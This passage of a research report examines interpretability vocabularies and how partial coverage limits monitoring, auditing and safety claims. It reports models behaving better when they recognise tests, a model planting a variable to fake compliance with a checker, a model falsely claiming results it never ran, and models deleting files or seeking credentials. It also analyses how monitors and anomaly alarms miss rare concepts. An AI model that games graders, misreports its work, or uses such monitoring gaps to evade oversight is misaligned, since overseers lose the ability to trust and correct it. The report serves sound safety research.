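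Most of these are surface details, which expert schemes leave out on purpose but a model needs. For example, a model has to choose between "colour" and "color" and keep using the same spelling.

The discovered concepts are somewhat less coherent than the labelled ones. They mostly score between 0.20 and 0.30 on a combination of three measures of the directions, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for labelled concepts. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear (7 to 8 out of 10), but it saw only their top tokens and assigned names. A list of clearly related tokens doesn't show when the concept is active, and a concept that slightly affects many tokens may not have such a list.

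### Describing activations with text

The second approach replaces the fixed list with text, so a description can combine concepts in any way language allows. In a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), one model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. It works like an SAE with text in place of the list of feature strengths.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, warn that the description may reflect the describing model's general knowledge rather than what the activation contains. They add that training may teach the two models to exploit quirks of the rebuilding step, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description means what it appears to mean. A description is also limited to concepts for which the describing model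 has words.

Their alternative is to write an *example* instead of a description. They fine-tuned a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction $v$ and write a text that activates it. They then ran the text through the original model and scored it by the best match at any token:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

Here $h_t(x)$ is the original model's layer-42 activation at token $t$ of text $x$. Training needs no labels, and anyone with the original model can check an example by running the model on it.

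In one test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the method activations from 400 unseen passages and measured how closely the new texts reproduced them. They first subtracted the average activation, because activations share a large common part that would make any two look similar:

| Method | Cosine with the target | Cosine squared |
|---|---|---|
| Best match in 10 million tokens of existing text | 0.60 | 36% |
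| NLA | 0.64–0.74 | 41–55% |
| Trained example writer | 0.80–0.87 | 64–76% |

The last column roughly converts the cosines to shares of variance explained. If the new activation were rescaled to the best length for matching the target, the squared error would be $1 - \cos^2$ of the target's squared length, so a cosine of 0.60 corresponds to about 36% of the variance, not 60%. The conversion is approximate because the cosines are averages and each target would need its own best length.

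The comparison also disadvantages NLAs because their text goes to the original model instead of the reconstruction model they were trained with. The figures in the table therefore measure how well the text works as an example, not how much of an activation an NLA can reconstruct.

A high cosine doesn't mean that anyone understands the activation. The passage that produced an activation would score a perfect 1, but repeating the passage would explain nothing. The examples are informative only when a reader can see what several of them have in common, which may be difficult for natural activations because they mix word identity, grammar, position and topic.

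Directions for a single concept are easier. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts by subtracting average activations, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral foundations. A language model saw eight texts for each direction and chose the concept from ten options. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with the trained writer's examples, 92.8% with text from the NLA and 61.4% with the best matches from existing text. These results show that examples can convey a known concept. The test used only concepts that people can already name and included the right name among the options, so it doesn't show that examples would help anyone recognise an unfamiliar concept.

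The method also never activated 6.5% of the SAE features it was tested on. In another test, the researchers trained small add-ons that made a model produce a particular list of words after a trigger. When the trigger was a topic word such as "violin", 69% of the examples generated for its direction named the trigger. When it was a three-digit code, none of the generated examples named it, but 5% of the best matches from existing text did. So when a direction represents something very specific, the method can generate fluent examples that don't show what it is.

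Examples that activate a feature more strongly don't always lead to better descriptions of it. For the SAE features, an automated explainer wrote worse descriptions from the trained writer's examples than from ordinary text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues note that the writer's examples are less varied, which may be part of the reason. An explainer that sees eight similar texts about violins can't tell whether the feature responds to violins, string instruments or music in general.

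### Coining words and teaching concepts

Descriptions and examples both work best for concepts that people already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide the world up differently, and propose coining new words for concepts that people lack. They demonstrate this by adding a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. One word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes the answers more varied.

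A trained word of this kind can have a more precise meaning than "long" or "varied". But length and variety are human concepts, so the demonstration shows that people can give a model a more precise term, not that they can learn a concept from it. To learn one, they would need examples or an explanation, because a new name alone doesn't tell them what the word means.

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine comes from chess. Schut describes a process for finding concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and teaching them to experts. The process locates a concept in the program's activations, checks that it influences the program's behaviour, and then puts it into a form people can learn from. In the study mentioned at the start of this report, four grandmasters learned from board positions and AlphaZero's moves, and all four solved more of the concept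 puzzles afterwards.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practising on similar positions. Still, unlike the methods above, the experiment tested whether the players understood the concept well enough to apply it to positions they hadn't seen, so a plausible-sounding description wasn't enough.

Chess also makes this kind of test unusually easy because the rules are fixed, the players already had thousands of hours of experience, and researchers can compare their answers with AlphaZero's preferred move. Language has no equivalent of the best move, but researchers could show people examples that activate a direction in a language model, then ask them to predict which new texts will activate it. People who predicted correctly would have learned something about the direction, even if they couldn't name it.

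### Coverage, stability and checking

The approaches have different strengths, and none is better than an expert scheme in every respect:

| Vocabulary | How much it covers | Does it stay the same? | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert scheme | 1–3% of token variance for word class; probably less for clinical, legal and moral labels on ordinary text | yes, within an edition | label text by written rules and measure agreement |
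| Labelled concepts in Steerling-8B | no separate figure | the names do, but the directions can change | compare the name with typical words |
| Discovered concepts in Steerling-8B | 0.876 of logit size together with the labelled ones | nothing ensures it | read the tokens that the direction promotes |
| Text written for an activation | cosine of 0.80–0.87 for the best method | new text each time | run the text through the model |
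| Concepts taught to people | a few at a time | depends on what people learn | test people on new cases |

The entries for coverage can't be ranked because they measure different things. A fair comparison would use the same activations and the same definition of variance for every method. It would also account for how much information each description contains, since a 50-word text can convey far more about one activation than a single yes/no label can.

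Giving concepts the same names in every model doesn't ensure that the names fit equally well. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents keeping one list across model sizes and training runs as an advantage, and this does make models easier to compare. But in the experiment on leakage, the same names fitted their directions well under one training schedule and poorly under another. Expert schemes have the same problem when researchers fit a new probe to each model, although every probe can be tested against the same expert labels. Discovered concepts don't have fixed names. Since SAEs trained from different starting weights share only some of their features, researchers should check whether a retrained Steerling would discover the same concepts before relying on any one of them.

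The vocabularies also differ in which steps people check. Clinicians can check whether a sentence expresses anhedonia, and running the sentence through the model shows whether it activates a given direction. Both checks matter for a named direction, but neither alone shows what the direction means. Steerling-8B relies on a language model for that step, asking it to judge whether a direction's top tokens fit its name.

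Researchers could also combine the approaches by starting with an expert scheme and using text only for what the scheme misses. They would look for directions that recur in the remainder and write examples for each. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' method accepts any direction, so it wouldn't need new labels. Experts could then decide whether the examples show a missing category, a distinction their scheme codes too coarsely, or a detail such as spelling that they have good reason to ignore.

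## What the unexplained part means for oversight

People who oversee an AI system, such as a laboratory's safety staff or outside auditors, can use a vocabulary of named concepts in three ways. They can monitor a deployed model and raise an alert whenever a listed concept appears, audit a model before release for anything that ought to delay it, or use the results to support a claim that the model is safe. *Coverage*, the share of activation variance that the vocabulary explains, is a poor measure of how well the vocabulary serves these uses. A concept's share depends on how common it is and how far it moves the activations, and neither is closely related to how dangerous the concept is.

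### How much a small remainder can hold

Suppose a model represents a dangerous concept on one token in 10,000, and the squared distance between the average activations with and without it is a quarter of the total variance. By the prevalence formula, the concept explains about 0.0001 × 0.25, or 0.0025%, of the variance. A vocabulary with 99% coverage leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, which is enough for 400 such concepts.

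High coverage does rule out missing concepts that are both common and large. If a vocabulary leaves a share $u$ of the variance unexplained, a missing concept that doesn't overlap with the listed ones can't explain more than $u$. In the notation of the prevalence formula, this means

$$\frac{D^2}{V} \le \frac{u}{p(1-p)}$$

With 99% coverage, a missing concept present on half of all tokens can have a squared distance of at most 4% of the variance. For a concept present on one token in 10,000, the limit is 100 times the variance, which is no limit in practice. Even 4% would be enough for a near-perfect probe in the earlier example with 1,000 directions.

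Low coverage isn't a warning sign. Word class explains only 1–3% of token variance in the small models that Houghton and colleagues studied, and nobody takes that as evidence that those models are dangerous. The remaining 97–99% may reflect only word identity, position and topic.

### Coverage in the three jobs

A monitor for a deployed model only has to detect the concepts on its list, so it should be judged by how many real cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Adding thousands of unrelated labels to the vocabulary would increase coverage without improving the monitor. Coverage is useful here mainly as a reminder of how much of what the model represents is not monitored.

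Anthropic describes a monitor of this kind in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the model. The researchers found SAE features for a list of concepts that included deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend). They flagged training transcripts where a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% of a comparison set. A pipeline based on Claude then sorted these into clusters and dropped those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

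In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score. The researchers didn't need to know the SAE's coverage to find this. But they had to add features to their original list that they noticed while investigating individual transcripts.

An audit is more open-ended. A real problem it finds is still real even if coverage is low, but the value of finding nothing depends on how often the audit detects problems that exist. Anthropic measured this by training a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. According to MPT Solutions' blog post *Claude Was Always Thinking Ahead Now We Can Read It*, an auditor identified the motive 12–15% of the time with natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations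 in words, and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

That is a big improvement, but a clean result still means little at such rates. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden motive, and the audit would find it 15% of the time and never report one that isn't there. After a clean audit, the probability is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

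A vocabulary has to explain more of a model to support a claim of safety than to support other claims. Barez and colleagues give the example of researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no "deception circuit", although one could be in the other 70%. They want researchers to state what fraction they examined and limit their claims to that part, for example the components with the top 10% of attribution scores (estimates of how much each component affects the output).

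This is good advice, but readers could still assume that examining 90% of the variance gives a 90% chance of having examined the dangerous part. That would follow only if danger were spread in proportion to variance, and a rare concept takes up little variance even if it is dangerous. Attribution scores have the same problem if researchers compute them on ordinary text, where a rarely used mechanism will rank low.

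A tested monitor can support a narrower but more useful claim about how rare one listed concept is. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cases of that concept, and reviewers find no real case among its alerts on 10 million messages. Then, with 95% confidence, the concept occurs in fewer than about one message in 3 million. The calculation assumes that real cases resemble the ones in the test, and the result applies only to that concept.

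### Concepts about the model's own situation

The schemes in the earlier sections describe language and people. None has a label for "this conversation is a test" or "a program will grade this answer", because the annotators who apply them have no reason to mark such things. These concepts may matter more to an overseer than any symptom or moral foundation. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, good test results no longer predict how it will behave in use. OpenAI notes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, and worries that future models could use it to get around oversight.

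The annotation schemes leave out these concepts, even though anyone can understand one like "the model thinks it is being tested". Labelling examples of them is harder than describing them, because researchers know whether a conversation is a test but not whether the model has recognised it as one. They can compare prompts that contain the words "this is a test" with prompts that don't, but the resulting direction may only track whether a text mentions tests.

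### What laboratories found

The problem became clear in 2025, when Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on *agentic misalignment* tests. These tests put a model in a scenario where it could, for example, blackmail someone. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often written that it was being tested, and the company didn't trust its behaviour there to be representative.

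Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers attempts to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. The rate rose to about 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from its activations.

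In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used steering to suppress test awareness. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly the model's willingness to help with misuse, and had little effect on power-seeking or self-preservation. Part of such a rise could come from the disturbance that any steering causes, so Anthropic also steered with random directions, which had smaller or no clear effects.

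The 2026 system cards also estimate how often models recognise a test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the figures come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that read the model's written reasoning. Anthropic also examined activations, to catch awareness that the model never put into words:

| Source | Evidence | What was counted | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | text and descriptions of activations | turns in simulated audits | 7.6%, and another 9.4% unclear |
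| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | text and descriptions of activations | turns in the company's own coding sessions | about 0.3% |
| MPT Solutions, on Claude models | descriptions of activations | problems in a coding benchmark | 26% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | written reasoning | samples from Apollo's tests | 41.1% or 50.6%, depending on reasoning effort |

These rates can't be used to rank the models, because the tests, evidence and units all differ. The unit alone makes a large difference. In the Mythos Preview audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, but 28.7% of separate conversations showed some awareness that the model didn't express.

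The first two rows are more comparable, and they show how much a concept's share of variance depends on the text. If test awareness moved the activation by a squared distance equal to 5% of the variance, it would explain about 0.35% of the variance across the audit turns but only 0.015% across the coding turns. An overseer who measured coverage on ordinary use would hardly notice whether the vocabulary included test awareness.

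Measurements of test awareness are still rough. Anthropic also built a test-awareness direction from contrasting prompts, and its scores correlated only weakly with the descriptions of activations. The descriptions can invent details, so neither method is a reliable standard for judging the other. Apollo reasonably regards GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as little evidence either way, because the model showed so much test awareness and the testing period was short. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

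Researchers also found signs that models represent how someone will grade their work. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Descriptions of its activations referred to signalling compliance to a checker, although the model wrote nothing about a checker. Anthropic didn't test whether this representation affected what the model did.

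Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 adds concepts that a future list could include. An investigating model used an NLA to look for differences between what an early version of the model wrote and what its activations contained. In some cases, the early version seemed to treat an action as approved by the user when it wasn't, or to have chosen a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. In another case, it claimed that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, but according to the NLA's description, the model had never run anything.

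The last example is less conclusive than it looks because the session had no tools for running code, so the describing model may have worked out from other information in the activation that the claim was false. The investigator also mostly read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so its findings show what can happen but not how often.

Even after a concept has been found in a model, an alert based on it can be ambiguous, because a strong signal could precede either a dangerous action or a refusal. In one session, Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. Weakening this feature made the search less likely because the model didn't consider searching. Strengthening it also made the search less likely, because the model refused to continue more often.

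Emotion labels can mislead in the same way. Steering an earlier Claude model towards "calm" reduced blackmail, but steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. An overseer who treated calm as reassuring because of the earlier result would have misjudged Mythos Preview.

### The remainder as an alarm

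No list can contain a concept that nobody has thought of, but a large remainder might still show that something is unusual. An overseer can build an alarm on this by measuring the squared length of the remainder, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, on ordinary messages and finding the value that only 0.1% of them exceed. The alarm then flags any new message that exceeds this value.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10 million messages would produce about 10,000 alerts even if every message were harmless. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. If 100 of the messages were dangerous and the alarm caught half of them, about one alert in 200 would be real.

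The alarm may catch fewer than half of cases, because it measures only the size of the remainder, not its direction. Suppose the remainder on ordinary messages is bell-shaped noise, spread evenly over 1,000 directions. If a dangerous concept adds a shift with a squared length of 25% of the remainder's variance, the alarm catches about 97% of cases. If the shift is only 5%, it catches fewer than 3%. A probe that measured the remainder along the concept's direction would catch nearly all cases of either size at the same rate of false alarms.

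An expert scheme is an awkward basis for this alarm because every incoming message has to be labeled first, while an SAE doesn't need labels. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested an SAE version on six models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They collected activations from the end of about 206,000 safe responses per model and sorted them into clusters with similar SAE features. For each cluster, they selected a small set of features and adjusted the SAE slightly to rebuild the cluster's activations. The alarm assigns a new response to the nearest cluster, rebuilds its activation with that cluster's features and scores the remainder. A response can therefore trigger the alarm by combining familiar features in an unfamiliar way.

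The unsafe examples covered harmful requests, hateful language and attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe responses, the alarm caught 45–72% of the unsafe ones in the five larger models. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 91–96%. The comparison favours the probe, because the alarm is meant to catch kinds of unsafe response that nobody has labelled. But at this threshold, 10 million safe responses would produce 500,000 false alerts, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer unsafe responses.

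The SAE may contribute little to the alarm's performance. The alarm's average AUC over the five larger models was 0.909. A standard measure of an activation's distance from the average, adjusted for how activations normally vary, reached 0.893 without any vocabulary.

Unfamiliar but harmless text is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of such text to the test of a related alarm, which scores each response by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. The alarm's AUC was 0.76 to 0.94 before the addition and 0.27 to 0.75 after it. For three of the six models, the new AUC was below 0.5, so the alarm tended to score harmless responses as more unusual than unsafe ones.

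The researchers largely fixed this by adjusting the scores for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. Both types of alarm then had AUCs of at least 0.96. The remainder alarm slightly outperformed the supervised probe on all six models, and the distance alarm did so on four. But the adjustment used samples from the same datasets as the test, so the results show that a few examples of a new problem help a lot, not that the alarms can detect a problem when no examples of it are available.

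*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change, from *semantic shift*, in which the correct labels for the inputs change. This distinction helps explain the difficulty, because a remainder alarm can detect only changes that affect the activations. It may flag the first message in a rare dialect but miss an ordinary-looking request that has become dangerous because of events outside the conversation.

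### Four responses to partial coverage

One response is to expand the vocabulary, as Guide Labs did with the 33,732 labels of Steerling-8B. The findings on test awareness support this, because many of the missing concepts have plain English names. Automation could also make long lists more accurate. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system that finds SAE features for a requested subject, proposes descriptions and tests them on new prompts. The system first described one feature as expressions about technology and troubleshooting, then corrected the description to informal French phrasing. It can also report that a feature has no single meaning.

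The overall results are weaker than they appear. With two of the three language models tested, a revised description beat the original for about 80% of features. But each original had up to four revisions, and with four, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance if all five descriptions were equally good. With the third model, revisions won only 64% of the time. The system also starts from a request, such as a search for features related to explosives, so someone still has to think of the subject.

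Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose adding new words for concepts that people don't have. The laboratories used labelled features and written descriptions, which can only return concepts that already have words, so the fact that researchers could describe everything they found in ordinary English doesn't show that new words are unnecessary. Barez and colleagues also warn that several descriptions can fit the same behaviour, and that the most intuitive one may not match the computation. But an overseer has to act on an alert, and a new word doesn't help with that until someone has learned what it predicts.

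*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team, proposes judging methods by how well they perform on a task with a measurable result, based partly on the team's experience with SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reduce SAEs' reconstruction error, then found it unclear what a lower but non-zero error meant. It had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods for countering test awareness in Claude.

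This seems clearly right for monitoring, since a coverage figure can't replace a measured catch rate. The approach is weaker for unknown problems, because a test needs examples of the problem. Planting a hidden motive, as Anthropic did, provides some examples, but a planted motive may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by itself. One commenter on the post objects that important scientific discoveries rarely come from pursuing measurable short-term goals. That is a fair reason for some researchers to keep studying the unexplained part, but it doesn't justify an overseer relying on that part before understanding it.

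Barez and colleagues take the remaining position, that partial coverage gives false assurance when it is used to support safety claims. The arithmetic of rare concepts supports them. They think partial understanding combined with good behavioural safeguards may still be enough for ordinary services, though not necessarily for high-stakes ones. They don't conclude that developers must understand a model completely before releasing it, which may be impossible. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, also doubts that anyone will understand models well enough to give "robust guarantees", but he thinks interpretability is already useful for safety.

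Even when part of a model's representations remains unexplained, a developer can help readers by publishing the list of concepts, the catch rate and false-alarm rate for each, the kind of text used in the tests, and the results of a search for problems that someone else had planted. The statement "We found no deception, and our vocabulary explains 80% of the variance" gives readers very little useful information.
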